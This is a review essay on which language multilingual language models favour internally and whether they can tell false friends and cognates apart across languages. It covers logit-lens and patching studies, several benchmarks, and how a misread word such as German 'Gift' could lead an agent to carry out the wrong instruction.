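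The latent language depends heavily on the training text. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on 54 word-translation tasks. When translating from English into Chinese, Llama 3.1-8B showed mainly English until the final layers. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model with extra Chinese training, showed mainly Chinese in most layers. Aya-23-8B, trained on a more balanced mixture, showed several languages at once in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, although English was still the strongest. Across the three models, the output language changed the internal pattern for 12 of the 13 languages tracked, while the input language changed it for only seven. The lens results seem to depend more on the output language than on the input language.

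A model's size also affects which language it favours in its middle layers. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) gave multiple-choice questions in many languages to Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. At regular intervals through the layers, they compared the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of their English translations. The middle layers of the smaller models favoured English, while the larger models shifted towards the question's language, from layer 22 onwards in Gemma 2 27B. Answers read from the layers in English were usually more accurate than those read in the question's language, and steering smaller models towards English improved their scores.

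How English a layer looks also depends on the instrument. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same internal states:

- The ordinary logit lens.
- The *tuned lens*, which first learns a correction for each layer so that its output resembles the model's final prediction.
- A statistical model of where the states for each language usually lie, which involves no decoding into words.

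The ordinary lens found much more English than the other two methods, which tended to find the language of the task. Each method has a weakness that could explain this. The ordinary lens assumes that a matrix meant for the last layer also works in the middle layers. The tuned lens learns to predict the final, non-English word, so it may hide a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The third method could mistake a difference in script for a difference in language, though its results were stable across subject areas. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different things and that none reveals a single internal language.

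### Changing a layer to see what it does

*Activation patching* changes a model's internal state, whereas the logit lens only reads it. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes running a model on one prompt, saving the numbers at some point inside it, and writing them over the corresponding numbers while the model processes a second prompt. Any change in the output must then come from the saved numbers.

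For example, one prompt might ask a model to translate the French word "fleur" (flower) into English, and another might ask for it in Chinese. If copying activations from the English run into the Chinese run makes the model answer "flower", those activations carried the output language. If the copied activations come instead from a run that translates "neige" (snow) into Chinese, and the answer becomes "雪" (snow), they carried the word's meaning.

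In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used this method to find out when each kind of information takes effect. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the state at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a good translation of a different sentence. Any effect that both patches produce can't depend on the sentence's content.

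In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, patches before layer 15 did almost nothing. At layer 16 a patch from a run that translated into English turned most outputs into English, and it made no difference whether it came from the same sentence. Both patches raised the output's textual overlap with the English reference translation by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale. The content took effect one layer later. On a reading test with four possible answers, a patch from the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while patches from other questions never did much better than guessing. Most other target languages took effect only at layers 22 to 24. The order was the same in two more models:

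| Model | Number of layers | English default | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

*Layer at which each kind of information first takes effect, from Qian and Scherrer.*

Qian and Scherrer describe the early group as English or other high-resource languages in Latin script. Their evidence that Latin script itself matters is weak, because all six pairs that showed the early switch have English as the target. Swedish, which also uses Latin letters, belongs to the late group, although patching rarely produced Swedish at all.

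These patches were all applied at the last token of the prompt, a fixed label such as "Chinese:", after which the model starts to write. The words of the sentence come earlier and pass through the same layers at their own positions. The patches therefore show that content takes effect at the label at layer 17, but they don't show when a word like "brand" acquired its meaning, or whether the models choose English before processing the meaning of a sentence. The researchers also patched the source text, in pairs that shared a source language, and saw no effect, which is unsurprising because the text was the same in both runs.

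### When the text mixes languages

In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent mixed text. *Language anchoring* is the tendency of a mixed sentence's internal state to lie closer to the state of its translation in one of the two languages. If m is the average state of the mixed question's tokens, s the average for the same question entirely in the first language and t the average for it in the second, then

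anchor bias = cos(m, s) − cos(m, t)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A positive bias means the mixed question is closer to the first language. To compare models, Park and colleagues also corrected for the similarity that even unrelated questions have.

Researchers tested ten models on 955 factual questions, pairing English with each of nine other languages. For example, "Who wrote 오만과 편견?" has English grammar and a Korean book title (*Pride and Prejudice*), while another version has Korean grammar and the English title. In the upper half of the layers, the average bias was +0.246 for questions with English grammar and −0.320 for those with the other language's grammar. On a 100-point scale, the models scored 14.8 on the English questions, 11.3 on mixed questions with English grammar, 8.7 on mixed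 questions with the other grammar, and 6.7 on questions entirely in the other language. Much of the drop from the English score therefore probably reflects how poorly the models answer in those languages, with or without mixing.

When the researchers replaced English with Spanish as the first language, the gap between the two kinds of mixed question barely changed, from 0.566 to 0.541, so anchoring is not a preference for English. In a further test, they reordered the same words and found that the language of the words determines which side a sentence falls on and the grammar determines how far.

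By this measure, "send everyone the brand protocol" should be very close to an ordinary English sentence, because its grammar and every other word are English. That would favour the wrong meaning of "brand". But anchor bias is averaged over a whole question, so a sentence can score as English even when one of its words has a Dutch meaning.

### From English-like layers to the English meaning

The word "brand" could be English or Dutch. To predict that a model will give it the English meaning because its middle layers lean towards English, we have to assume that the lean exists, that it affects the words a model reads, that it favours the meaning a spelling has in English, and that it outweighs the context.

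There is good evidence that models trained mostly on English lean towards English meanings, though the size of the effect depends on the probe. By the same reasoning, Chinese-LLaMA-2 should lean towards Chinese meanings.

Whether the lean affects reading is mostly untested. Wendler and colleagues, Trinley and colleagues, and Qian and Scherrer all examined the last position of the prompt, and Schut and colleagues examined words as the model wrote them. Even at an earlier position, the logit lens decodes the word likely to come next, which may not show how the model interpreted the word it just read.

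The language a model answers in is also a poor guide to whether it understood the question. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, tested Qwen-3-32B in six languages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With English instructions around the question, the share of answers in the question's language fell from 45% to 8% as the model drifted into English, but accuracy rose from 52% to 61%.

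The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a model that converts words into English will also choose their English meanings. When Llama-2 processed "fleur", the English word in its middle layers was "flower", a correct translation. The equivalent for the Dutch "brand" would be "fire", which is as much an English word as "label" or "trademark". A model could therefore convert everything into English without confusing the two meanings. Of the two explanations for the English stage, translation leaves more room for error, because a model that translated word by word might leave "brand" unchanged. If the middle layers hold concepts, closeness to English doesn't favour either meaning.

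A model trained mostly on English might still prefer the English meaning of "brand" simply because it has seen the word more often in English. This would produce the same mistakes as a latent-language effect, so researchers couldn't distinguish the two from the model's answers alone.

The closest behavioural evidence comes from Tanwar and colleagues, who put words from one language into sentences in another, replacing similar-looking words that fit the context. They asked Llama-3.1 what the inserted words meant, and linguists classified its replies. English words in French, German or Spanish sentences kept their English meaning in 62% of cases. French, German and Spanish words in English sentences took on the English meaning in 60% to 69% of cases. The model thus favoured the English meaning in both directions, as the inference predicts. But the paired words were only near matches, such as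 "balloon" and Spanish "balón" (ball). "Balloon" is still an English word in a Spanish sentence, so reading it as English is not clearly a mistake. The test also can't separate a latent-language effect from an effect of word frequency.

Models use context to tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, but a measurement can easily miss this. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) followed English words such as "bank" through GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The states for the two meanings moved apart until the middle layers and then partly back together. In Qwen, the median distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. The predictions for the next word kept diverging to the end, so two meanings can have similar representations in the last layers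 and still lead to different outputs. This weakens the worrying finding by Škrjanec and colleagues that false friends have similar Dutch and English representations, because they measured similarity in the last layer, where it is least informative. Kallini and colleagues compared tokens in a single middle layer, and neither study followed a word from layer to layer.

### An experiment that would settle it

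Scott and colleagues also patched the state of an ambiguous word from one sentence into another. In the middle layers, this made 66% to 79% of the ten likeliest next tokens match those of the donor sentence. In the late layers, at least 95% matched, but that is almost automatic because the model computes its prediction from the patched state. Some of their pairs, such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", give the clue after the ambiguous word. A model that reads from left to right has the same state at "bank" in both sentences, so using this method to test how a model represents a collision would require putting the clue first.

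A test of "brand" could ask the model to translate the word into French after a sentence that contains it. French has a different word for each meaning, and neither looks like "brand":

| Meaning | English | Dutch | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | fire | vuur | incendie |
| Trade name | label | merk | marque |

The experiment would have four steps:

1. *Check the vocabulary.* The model should answer "incendie" after a clearly Dutch sentence and "marque" after a clearly English one. Otherwise it may simply not know one of the words.
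2. *Trace the answer.* At the point where the model is about to answer, the logit lens would show which of the six words becomes likely in each layer. "Fire" would mean an English-like layer with the Dutch meaning, and "merk" a Dutch-like layer with the English meaning. Given how much the probes disagree, a second one should confirm the result.
3. *Swap the word.* Researchers would copy the state at "brand" from the Dutch sentence into the English one, layer by layer. The layers at which the answer changes from "marque" to "incendie" are those where the word's own state carries the Dutch meaning.
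4. *Push towards English.* Researchers would average the difference between the states of many other homographs in English and in Dutch sentences, and add it to the state at "brand" in a Dutch or mixed sentence. This average contains information about language but none about fires or trade names.

Step 4 tests the inference. If the answer changes from "incendie" to "marque", an internal lean towards English can select the English meaning. If it stays "incendie" or changes to the English word "fire", the lean affects at most the language of the answer. The word list should include homographs that appear in the training text more often as Dutch words than as English ones. If the model favours the Dutch meaning of those words when the context is unclear, word frequency is the more likely cause of its mistakes.

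## Can models tell false friends apart?

Several groups have tested whether models can distinguish look-alike words with different meanings, using only the models' outputs. The newest models in these tests date from spring 2026. The best of them classify look-alike pairs well when they see each word in a sentence, but are much worse at detecting a wrong word in a sentence when it isn't pointed out. There seem to be no published results for later models, which may well do better.

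### A test in Arabic and Hebrew

The most detailed recent test is SemCog Bench, which Liang and colleagues built from 1,858 pairs of similar-sounding Arabic and Hebrew words: 858 true cognates, 364 false friends and 636 loanwords.

In one of its two tasks, a model sees an Arabic sentence and a Hebrew sentence and has to choose whether only the Arabic one, only the Hebrew one, or both make sense. With true cognates and loanwords, both sentences always make sense. To make a false-friend question, an annotator translated a good sentence into the other language and then swapped the correct word for its false friend. For example, Arabic "kharif" means autumn, while the similar Hebrew "horef" means winter. The Hebrew translation of an Arabic sentence about autumn would then contain the word for winter, and only the Arabic sentence would make sense. Doing this in both directions gave 728 false-friend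 questions.

They tested 16 models. The table shows six of them, with two theoretical baselines for comparison.

| Model | True cognates | False friends | Loanwords | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.7 | 58.0 | 89.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7 | 57.7 | 90.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 91.5 | 50.8 | 94.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 35.6 | 93.1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.8 | 6.3 | 84.1 | 60.0 |
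| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 17.0 | 50.1 | 19.3 | 28.5 |
| *Always "both"* | 100 | 0 | 100 | 67.2 |
| *Random guessing* | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

*Correct answers when judging sentences, in percent. Model scores from Liang and colleagues.*

GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, both scored about 58% on false friends and about 90% on true cognates. The researchers left Google's Gemini out of the test because it wrote the first version of the sentences. They kept the related Gemma models, whose tiny lead may be partly due to familiar phrasing.

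Some of the false-friend questions may not have a clear answer. Words from a common root often have related meanings, like the Arabic word for meat and the Hebrew word for bread. If "She bought fresh meat at the market" becomes "She bought fresh bread at the market", the new sentence is also plausible. Liang and colleagues say that swapping in the false friend makes sentences implausible, but they give no scores for human readers, which would show how often it does.

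In another respect the task is easier than real reading. The two sentences in a false-friend question are near translations of each other, so a model can spot the odd word by comparing them. When a person misuses a word in a message, the model has no correct version in another language to compare it with.

### The habit of answering "both"

The gap of about 30 points between true cognates and false friends could come from a general tendency to answer "both", rather than from models assuming that similar words have the same meaning. "Both" is right for every true cognate and wrong for every false friend. A program that always gave that answer would get 67.2% of all the questions right, a higher score than 12 of the 16 models got.

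This habit can't fully explain how the strongest models answered. Gemma-4-31B got 58% of the false-friend questions right, so it answered "both" to at most 42% of them, compared with 91% of the true-cognate questions. A model that couldn't tell the two groups apart would have answered "both" equally often in each. Gemma can therefore identify many false friends, and when it misses one, it usually accepts both sentences.

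Other scores are weaker evidence of ability than they seem. DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 50.1% on false friends, almost the same as Qwen3.6-Plus's 50.8%, but it got only 17.0% of the true cognates right, so it rarely answered "both". A model that never answered "both" and picked one of the two sentences at random would also get half of the false friends right. DictaLM-2.0, a model built for Hebrew, scored between 29% and 35% on every type of word. Its detailed scores are consistent with picking the same letter every time.

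The benchmark's other task gives further evidence of such habits. The model is given only the two words and must label them as true cognates, false friends or loanwords. GPT-4o did better on false friends than on true cognates (71.4% against 62.5%), although it did far worse on false friends when judging sentences (35.6% against 94.6%). DeepSeek-v4-pro changed in the opposite direction, labelling 91.6% of the true cognates correctly but only 1.1% of the false friends. If either model's errors came from missing knowledge of the words' meanings, the same type of word should have been hard in both tasks. It seems more likely that each model is biased towards certain answers, and that the bias depends on how the question is asked.

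The same caution applies to a comparison with older methods. In a version of the task without loanwords, Liang and colleagues also tried FastText, which represents each word by one fixed list of numbers and compares the lists. It identified 61.5% of the false friends, against 43.1% for Gemma-4-31B. The researchers conclude that language models rely too much on similar form. But FastText also got many more true cognates wrong, and its overall accuracy was 61.7%, lower than the 70.2% that calling every pair a true cognate would give. Much of the gap in false friends identified comes from how readily each method labels a pair as false friends.

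The labels behind the percentages are also uncertain. A second expert checked 149 of the true-cognate and false-friend labels and disagreed with the first on 23. In 22 of those cases, one expert considered the pair true cognates and the other considered them false friends.

### Script, context and scale

The Arabic and Hebrew scripts share almost no tokens, so shared vocabulary entries can't fully explain why models struggle with these pairs. This qualifies Škrjanec and colleagues' finding that, in their small Dutch–English models, one language affected the other mainly when two words shared an entry. Larger models may learn from translations, names and dictionaries which Arabic letters correspond to which Hebrew ones, and so treat "kharif" and "horef" as similar.

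Liang and colleagues also made three other versions of the test: one with marks for the short vowels (which both languages normally leave out), one in phonetic symbols, and one in Latin letters. The original script was generally best. In Latin letters, GPT-5.4's accuracy at labelling pairs fell from 81.9% to 61.8%, and its accuracy at judging sentences fell from 79.0% to 24.3%, which is worse than guessing.

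Unfamiliar text is a more likely cause of the fall than shared tokens. Latin letters would give the two languages many more tokens in common, but vowel marks, which leave the scripts separate, did nearly as much damage to the sentence task. With vowel marks, GPT-5.4 fell to 33.1%. Automatic tools produced all three versions, and their mistakes could have made good sentences look wrong. Gemma-4-31B tended to accept only the Hebrew sentence when the text had vowel marks and only the Arabic one when it was in Latin letters, which suggests that its answers depended more on how the text looked than on what the words meant.

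Context helped most of the strong models. When the researchers showed each word in a sentence that used it correctly, GPT-5.4's accuracy in labelling pairs rose from 81.9% to 92.0%, Gemma-4-31B's from 78.5% to 91.0%, and GPT-4o's from 73.9% to 89.0%. The sentences probably helped partly because they show which word is meant when missing vowels let one written form stand for several words. Some smaller models got worse with context, including Aya-23-8B, which lost 13.1 points.

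GPT-5.4 labelled 92.0% of the pairs correctly when given the words in context, but found the faulty sentence in only 57.7% of the false-friend questions. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since the first includes true cognates and loanwords. The labelling prompt also names the two words and says what a false friend is, while the sentence task presents two sentences without marking the word that might be wrong. This difference matters for misread requests, because a model may distinguish two words when asked about them and still miss the difference when nothing in the prompt points to it.

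The effect of size is less clear. Liang and colleagues compared several sizes of three model families. In the two Qwen families, labelling improved up to about 14 billion parameters and then levelled off. When judging sentences, Qwen2.5 improved sharply between 14 and 32 billion parameters, while Qwen3 did best at 8 billion and much worse at 14 billion. The table shows that Qwen3-8B got 87.8% of the true cognates right and 6.3% of the false friends, so it must have answered "both" almost every time, which may explain its high score. A larger model that gave this answer less often could be better at distinguishing cognates from false friends and still get a lower total.

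The researchers also limited answers to 20 tokens for the open models, and for the commercial ones where the provider allowed it. This left almost no room to reason before answering. Many current models reason first, so the scores may understate what they can do.

### Why closely related languages are harder

False friends seem to be harder for models to identify in closely related languages, whereas most language tasks get harder as the languages become more distant. *False Friends or Cognates?* (Vázquez Abuín, Camacho-Collados and Garcia, 2026) tested models on six sets of cognates and false friends in Galician, Portuguese and Spanish. It reports clear progress in recent years. Larger models did better and small models struggled, and the more closely related language pairs tended to produce more errors.

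Cahyawijaya and colleagues had seen the same pattern two years earlier. On their benchmark, StingrayBench, models did worse on false friends between Indonesian and Malay, which are very similar, than on those between Indonesian and Tagalog. A lack of training text can't easily explain this, because Malay is better represented than Tagalog (0.21% of the text in one large multilingual collection, compared with 0.03%). Larger models were also no better than small ones at Indonesian and Malay false friends, although size usually helped with the other pairs.

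One plausible reason is that the rest of the sentence gives fewer clues to the language. Almost any Tagalog sentence contains words that no Indonesian sentence would, so the language of "pagi" is obvious. Many sentences are nearly the same in Indonesian and Malay, so the words around "polisi" (police or policy) often do little to show which language it is in. Word selection may also contribute, because the Indonesian–Malay pairs had to match exactly, while the Indonesian–Tagalog pairs could differ by one letter.

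It can also be hard to tell whether two words in related languages are false friends. Uban, Dinu and colleagues (2025), in *Friend or Foe?*, built a lexicon for Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Romanian, starting from dictionaries of word origins. Some pairs are obvious false friends, such as Romanian "aprinde" (to ignite) and French "apprendre" (to learn). Others overlap partly in meaning, such as Italian "amico", a friend, and Romanian "amic", which is closer to an acquaintance. Dictionaries give Italian "valigia" and Spanish "valija" the same main meaning, luggage, but a Spaniard would normally say "maleta". They gave pairs like "valigia" and "valija" a separate label and left them out of their experiments.

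The researchers used smaller language models, rather than a chatbot, to represent each word by the contexts in which it occurs. They measured the distance between the representations of the two words in a pair and called the pair a false friend if that distance passed a threshold. They then compared the results with linguists' labels using an F1 score, which rewards finding false friends and penalises flagging other pairs. For words inherited from a common ancestor, the best score ranged from 57% for Italian–Portuguese to 82% for Italian–Romanian. Scores for borrowed words varied much more, but some of those samples may have had as few as ten pairs.

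Uban and colleagues conclude that representations that take the surrounding sentence into account work better than fixed ones, but in their table of results for inherited words, each kind does better in five of the ten language pairs. The method sometimes detected differences in meaning that linguists had missed. Linguists had marked Spanish "marchar" and French "marcher" as having the same meaning, but the method measured a large distance between them. The French verb means to walk, for which Spanish uses "caminar" or "andar".

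Developers could use a lexicon like this as a list of words to check, and set the threshold as strictly as they liked. The lexicon doesn't show how a chatbot interprets those words.

### Do models default to the bigger language?

StingrayBench, from 2024, was the first benchmark of this kind for language models. It has 705 items (446 false friends and 259 true cognates) in Indonesian–Malay, Indonesian–Tagalog, Chinese–Japanese and English–German. Native speakers wrote the sentences. For "pagi", which means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog, an Indonesian speaker wrote a sentence meaning "This morning, I feel so happy". A Tagalog speaker translated it and replaced "umaga", the Tagalog word for morning, with "pagi", which changed "this morning" to "today's stingray".

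Cahyawijaya and colleagues gave models two tasks. The first, as in SemCog Bench, was to choose the more appropriate of two sentences or mark both as appropriate. The second was to answer yes or no to whether a single sentence used a given word correctly.

They summarised the results in two scores. Let a be a model's accuracy in one language and b its accuracy in the other, both between 0 and 1.

comprehension = √(a² + b²) / √2

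bias = (θ − 45°) / 45°, where θ = arctan(b / a)

Comprehension is 1 if the model is always right in both languages. Bias is 0 if the model is equally accurate in both, −1 if it is right only in the first language, and +1 if it is right only in the second.

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.9 in Indonesian and 0.4 in Tagalog. The squares, 0.81 and 0.16, add up to 0.97. The square root of that is 0.985, and dividing by √2 gives a comprehension of 0.70. For the bias, 0.4 divided by 0.9 is 0.444, which corresponds to an angle of 24.0°. This is 21.0° short of 45°, so the bias is −0.47, which means the model clearly leans towards Indonesian.

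The comprehension score should be read alongside the bias score, because a model that understands both languages equally well can score about the same as one that understands only one of them. A model with an accuracy of 0.7 in both Indonesian and Tagalog gets 0.70, while one that is always right in Indonesian and always wrong in Tagalog gets 0.71.

Many models had a comprehension score of 0.9 or higher on true cognates, but most were close to random guessing on false friends. The researchers conclude that models understand true cognates but cannot yet tell false friends apart. As with SemCog Bench, a tendency to answer "yes" would explain much of this. A model that answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question would be right about all the true cognates and about half of the false friends, because most false friends appear once in a correct sentence and once in an incorrect one. Phi-3 Small's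 results are another reason to suspect this tendency. The model officially supports only English, yet it averaged at least 0.9 on true cognates in the four language pairs, and it is hard to believe that it judged Malay, Tagalog and Japanese sentences that well on their merits.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that models tend to be biased towards languages with more training text. The strong biases appeared on true cognates and went in both directions. mT0-XXL and Cendol mT5 XL were biased towards the bigger language of each pair, while the Llama 3 models and BLOOMZ were biased towards the smaller one. A true cognate means the same in both languages, so a difference in accuracy can't come from reading the word in the wrong language. It may instead come from weaker knowledge of one language or a tendency to choose sentences in the other.

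Every model showed low bias on false friends, where a word really can have the wrong language's meaning. If a model always took "pagi" to mean morning, it would judge every Indonesian sentence with the word correctly and every Tagalog one incorrectly, for a bias of −1. A consistent default to the bigger language would therefore show up in the score, and none did. But a model that guesses or always says "yes" also has a bias near zero, so the result doesn't rule out a weaker preference. Models may also favor one language on some words and the other language on others, and these biases would cancel out in the average.

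Tests in which models write out meanings themselves give better evidence of an influence from English. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) used GPT-4o to translate 100 English words with many senses into nine languages, then asked 16 models for five meanings of each translated word. For example, French "cravate" means a necktie, but one model also gave it other senses of the English word "tie" and wrote a French sentence about trees tied together with neckties. Another model checked each meaning against dictionaries. On average, it rejected 20% of the meanings from the best model, Apertus-70B, and 41% of those from the worst, Llama-3.1-8B. About 70% of the rejected meanings matched an entry in an English dictionary.

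This test suggests that models sometimes give a foreign word all the meanings of its English translation. It doesn't test false friends, because "cravate" and "tie" look nothing alike. The design also makes English influence easy to find. Few words have five distinct meanings, so models had to stretch, and the English words were chosen because they have unusually many senses that a stretched answer could match. Badanin and colleagues treat their scores as a way to rank models, not as a measure of how much English interferes.

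### Older models and identical spellings

StingrayBench included both near matches and identical spellings but didn't compare them. Tanwar and colleagues compared them using five older models with seven or eight billion parameters: BLOOMZ, Mistral, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and LLaMA-3.1. They collected English words paired with Spanish, French and German ones, and divided the pairs into cognates, non-cognates (translations that look different) and what they call interlingual homographs. Many of these homographs are only near matches, such as English "blank" and Spanish "blanco", which can mean a target.

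They first measured the token overlap between the two words in each pair, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both words. If a tokenizer split "blank" into "bl" and "ank" and "blanco" into "bl" and "anco", one of three distinct tokens would be shared, for an overlap of 0.33. Depending on the language, the average overlap was between 0.32 and 0.40 for homographs, between 0.22 and 0.30 for cognates, and below 0.03 for non-cognates. Since words that share tokens also share letters, the overlap can't show whether a model's mistakes come from the shared tokens or from the similar spelling.

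In the first of three tasks, the models were given eight solved examples and then had to classify two words as having the same meaning or different meanings. Mistral, LLaMA-3 and LLaMA-3.1 correctly classified 94% to 99% of the cognates but only 25% to 37% of the homographs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. LLaMA-2 got 55% of the homographs right. BLOOMZ got 90% right, but only because it answered "different" to almost everything, so it got just 22% of the cognates and 10% of the non-cognates right.

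Identical spelling made the task much harder. The three LLaMA models and Mistral got every identically spelled cognate right but only 0% to 8.8% of the identically spelled homographs, so they must have answered "same meaning" to nearly every pair of identical words. On homographs with slightly different spellings, they scored 24% to 85%. The results table lists BLOOMZ at 0.97 and 0.96 for identically spelled German and Spanish homographs, and at 100.00 for French ones. The first two figures must be fractions rather than percentages, since 97% and 96% would fit BLOOMZ's other results.

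The models could have scored this low even if they had learned the second meaning, because the wording of the question makes "yes" a natural answer. It puts "gift" beside "gift" and asks if they mean the same thing, and only the mention of two languages at the start suggests otherwise.

The second task tested whether the models knew the meanings by having them choose between two definitions of a word in a named language. For homographs, the wrong definition was that of the look-alike. For Spanish "embarazada", the choice was between being pregnant and being embarrassed. In this task, homographs were about as hard as other words. The models' overall averages ranged from 48% to 65%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also reports averages of about 70% for each type of word, which can't be right if no model averaged more than 65%. LLaMA-2 chose the right English definition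 only about 20% of the time. That is well below the guessing rate, so it was probably failing to answer in the required form.

Tanwar and colleagues then checked whether knowing the definitions helped a model tell the words apart. For LLaMA-3.1 in English and Spanish, the *entropy* (a measure of uncertainty) of the same-or-different answers was 0.6972. Taking into account which definitions the model got right lowered it only to 0.6960, so those results were almost no help in predicting the same-or-different answers. The researchers conclude that the models judge pairs by spelling, not meaning. That fits the results for identical words, but the models' definitions were so close to guesswork that a real link would have been hard to detect.

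In the third task, which inserted words into sentences in another language, LLaMA-3.1 favoured English meanings in both directions. The model also had to name the word's language, and it was right 69% to 77% of the time, but identifying the language did not determine the meaning it gave. With French, German and Spanish words in English sentences, the model most often (48%) identified the word as not English and still gave it the meaning that suited the sentence.

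This isn't necessarily a mistake. One of the sentences is about a "balón" that slips from someone's hand at a fair and floats into the sky. Spanish "balón" means ball, but a sensible reader would assume the writer meant a balloon. Relying on context in the same way would make a model misread "send everyone the brand protocol", where the sentence is English but the writer means the Dutch word "brand" (fire).

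The model rarely flagged the odd sentences. It accepted them as sensible 92% of the time when it replaced the word's own meaning with one that fitted, and 76% of the time when it kept the word's own meaning, even though the sentence was written for a different one. As with SemCog Bench, the most common failure is accepting a sentence that should be questioned.

### Judging words and carrying out requests

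In all of these tests, the model makes a judgement about words or sentences. None of them checks what a model does when given a request to carry out, so they don't measure how often a collision leads to a wrong action.

Acting on a request could be easier than these tests. To send the right file, a model only has to pick the right meaning, not explain how two words are related or recognise a deliberately spoiled sentence. Earlier messages and the files themselves may also make the meaning obvious. But acting on a request could equally be harder, because a request doesn't come with a list of answers or a hint that a word may belong to another language.

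The existing scores are a poor basis for predicting which is the case. GPT-4o recognised 71.4% of the Arabic–Hebrew false friends when it had to label them, but only 35.6% when it had to judge sentences containing them. Both tasks tested the same words, and carrying out a request that uses those words differs more from either task than the two tasks differ from each other.

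## From a misread word to a wrongly followed instruction

No published study seems to have given a model an instruction with a collision in it and then checked what the model did. Researchers have measured related abilities, such as understanding mixed-language text and asking about unclear requests. The claim that collisions cause wrong actions therefore rests on an argument with three premises:

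1. Some instructions contain a collision that the context does not settle.
2. In some of these cases, the model acts on the meaning that the writer did not intend.
3. In some of those cases, it does not tell the user that another meaning was possible.

If all three premises are true, models sometimes carry out a different instruction from the one the writer meant, and the user has no reason to check. Each premise covers only "some" cases, so it is hard to reject any of them outright. How often the error occurs depends on how large each share is. It could be a weekly problem for a company, or it could hardly ever happen.

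### An invented example: "Gift" on a German stock list

Suppose a shop in Cologne sells household goods online. Its managers write in English, but the warehouse keeps its stock list in German. In December a manager tells an *agent* (a model that can operate software, here the shipping system) to "ship all items marked 'Gift' today". The list has five rows:

| Artikel (item) | English translation | Vermerk (note) |
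|---|---|---|
| Teeset | tea set | Geschenk |
| Duftkerze | scented candle | Geschenk |
| Rattenköder | rat bait | Gift |
| Unkrautvernichter | weedkiller | Gift |
| Gießkanne | watering can | – |

The manager means the Christmas presents, which the list marks "Geschenk". But a colleague who wanted to send dangerous goods to a disposal firm could have written the same sentence and meant the rat bait and the weedkiller. The agent has to decide from a handful of cues:

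| Cue | Reading it favours |
|---|---|
| The instruction is in English | Presents |
| It is December | Presents |
| Shops rarely ship all their poisons at once | Presents |
| "Marked" and the quotation marks suggest a copied label | Poison |
| The exact string "Gift" appears in the list | Poison |
| The list uses another word, "Geschenk", for presents | Poison |

The cues for the meaning "poison" are strong only if the manager has read the German list, and the agent may not know whether the manager has.

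An agent that reads "Gift" as English looks for the German equivalent and ships the tea set and the candle, while one that reads it as German, in which it means "poison", ships the rat bait and the weedkiller. An agent could also pass the word straight to the shipping system's search function, which compares letters and finds the two poisons. The agent could then ship rat bait even if the model represents "Gift" as a present in every layer, so the second premise is about the meaning a model acts on.

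The agent can report "2 items marked 'Gift' shipped" whichever pair it ships, so the manager sees the expected word and number. If the report named the items, the manager could spot the mistake, but only after the parcels had left.

### Where context runs out

Context usually makes the meaning of a word clear, so probably only a small share of instructions contain a collision that context doesn't resolve. But instructions are easier to misread than most text because they are short and their writers leave out whatever seems obvious. Context can also suggest the wrong meaning, as it does in "send everyone the brand protocol".

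Grammar is of limited help in telling false friends apart. Of the 379 Dutch–English false friends for which Škrjanec and colleagues had information on word type, only 4% were a content word in one language and a function word in the other. One example is "met", which is a verb in English and means "with" in Dutch. For the rest, a model would need a finer distinction, such as noun versus verb, or the meaning of the sentence.

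Even if such words are rare overall, some users could meet them often. Most people will never ask a model about "Gift" in a German list, but the shop in Cologne could do so every day. On the lists that Škrjanec and colleagues compiled, false friends make up about 15% of the words that Dutch and English spell alike. That figure counts dictionary entries and doesn't measure how often the words appear in instructions.

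Short commands are easier to misread because they offer little context. If a German hotel manager writes "send this to the chef", the message could be for the head cook or for the boss, since "Chef" means "boss" in German and a hotel has both.

Models can also misread labels and quoted terms, because a word in quotation marks may not be in the same language as the sentence around it. Two papers describe a related problem in agents' use of software. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) defines *argument language mismatch*, in which a model chooses the right function and the right fields but fills in a value in the wrong language. According to *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026), this usually happens because the model copies a value in the user's language while the software accepts only a fixed form, often English, so the call is invalid even though the model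 interpreted the request correctly.

An invalid call tends to produce a visible error. With a collision, the value is valid in both languages, so the search for "Gift" runs normally and returns real items. An automatic language check would not help, since "Gift" passes as either English or German.

Number words are risky because a wrong reading still gives a plausible number. German "Billion", like Spanish "billón", is a thousand times the English "billion". "Half 8" means 7:30 in Dutch but 8:30 in British English, so a Dutch employee who writes "move the call to half 8" could find everyone else joining an hour late.

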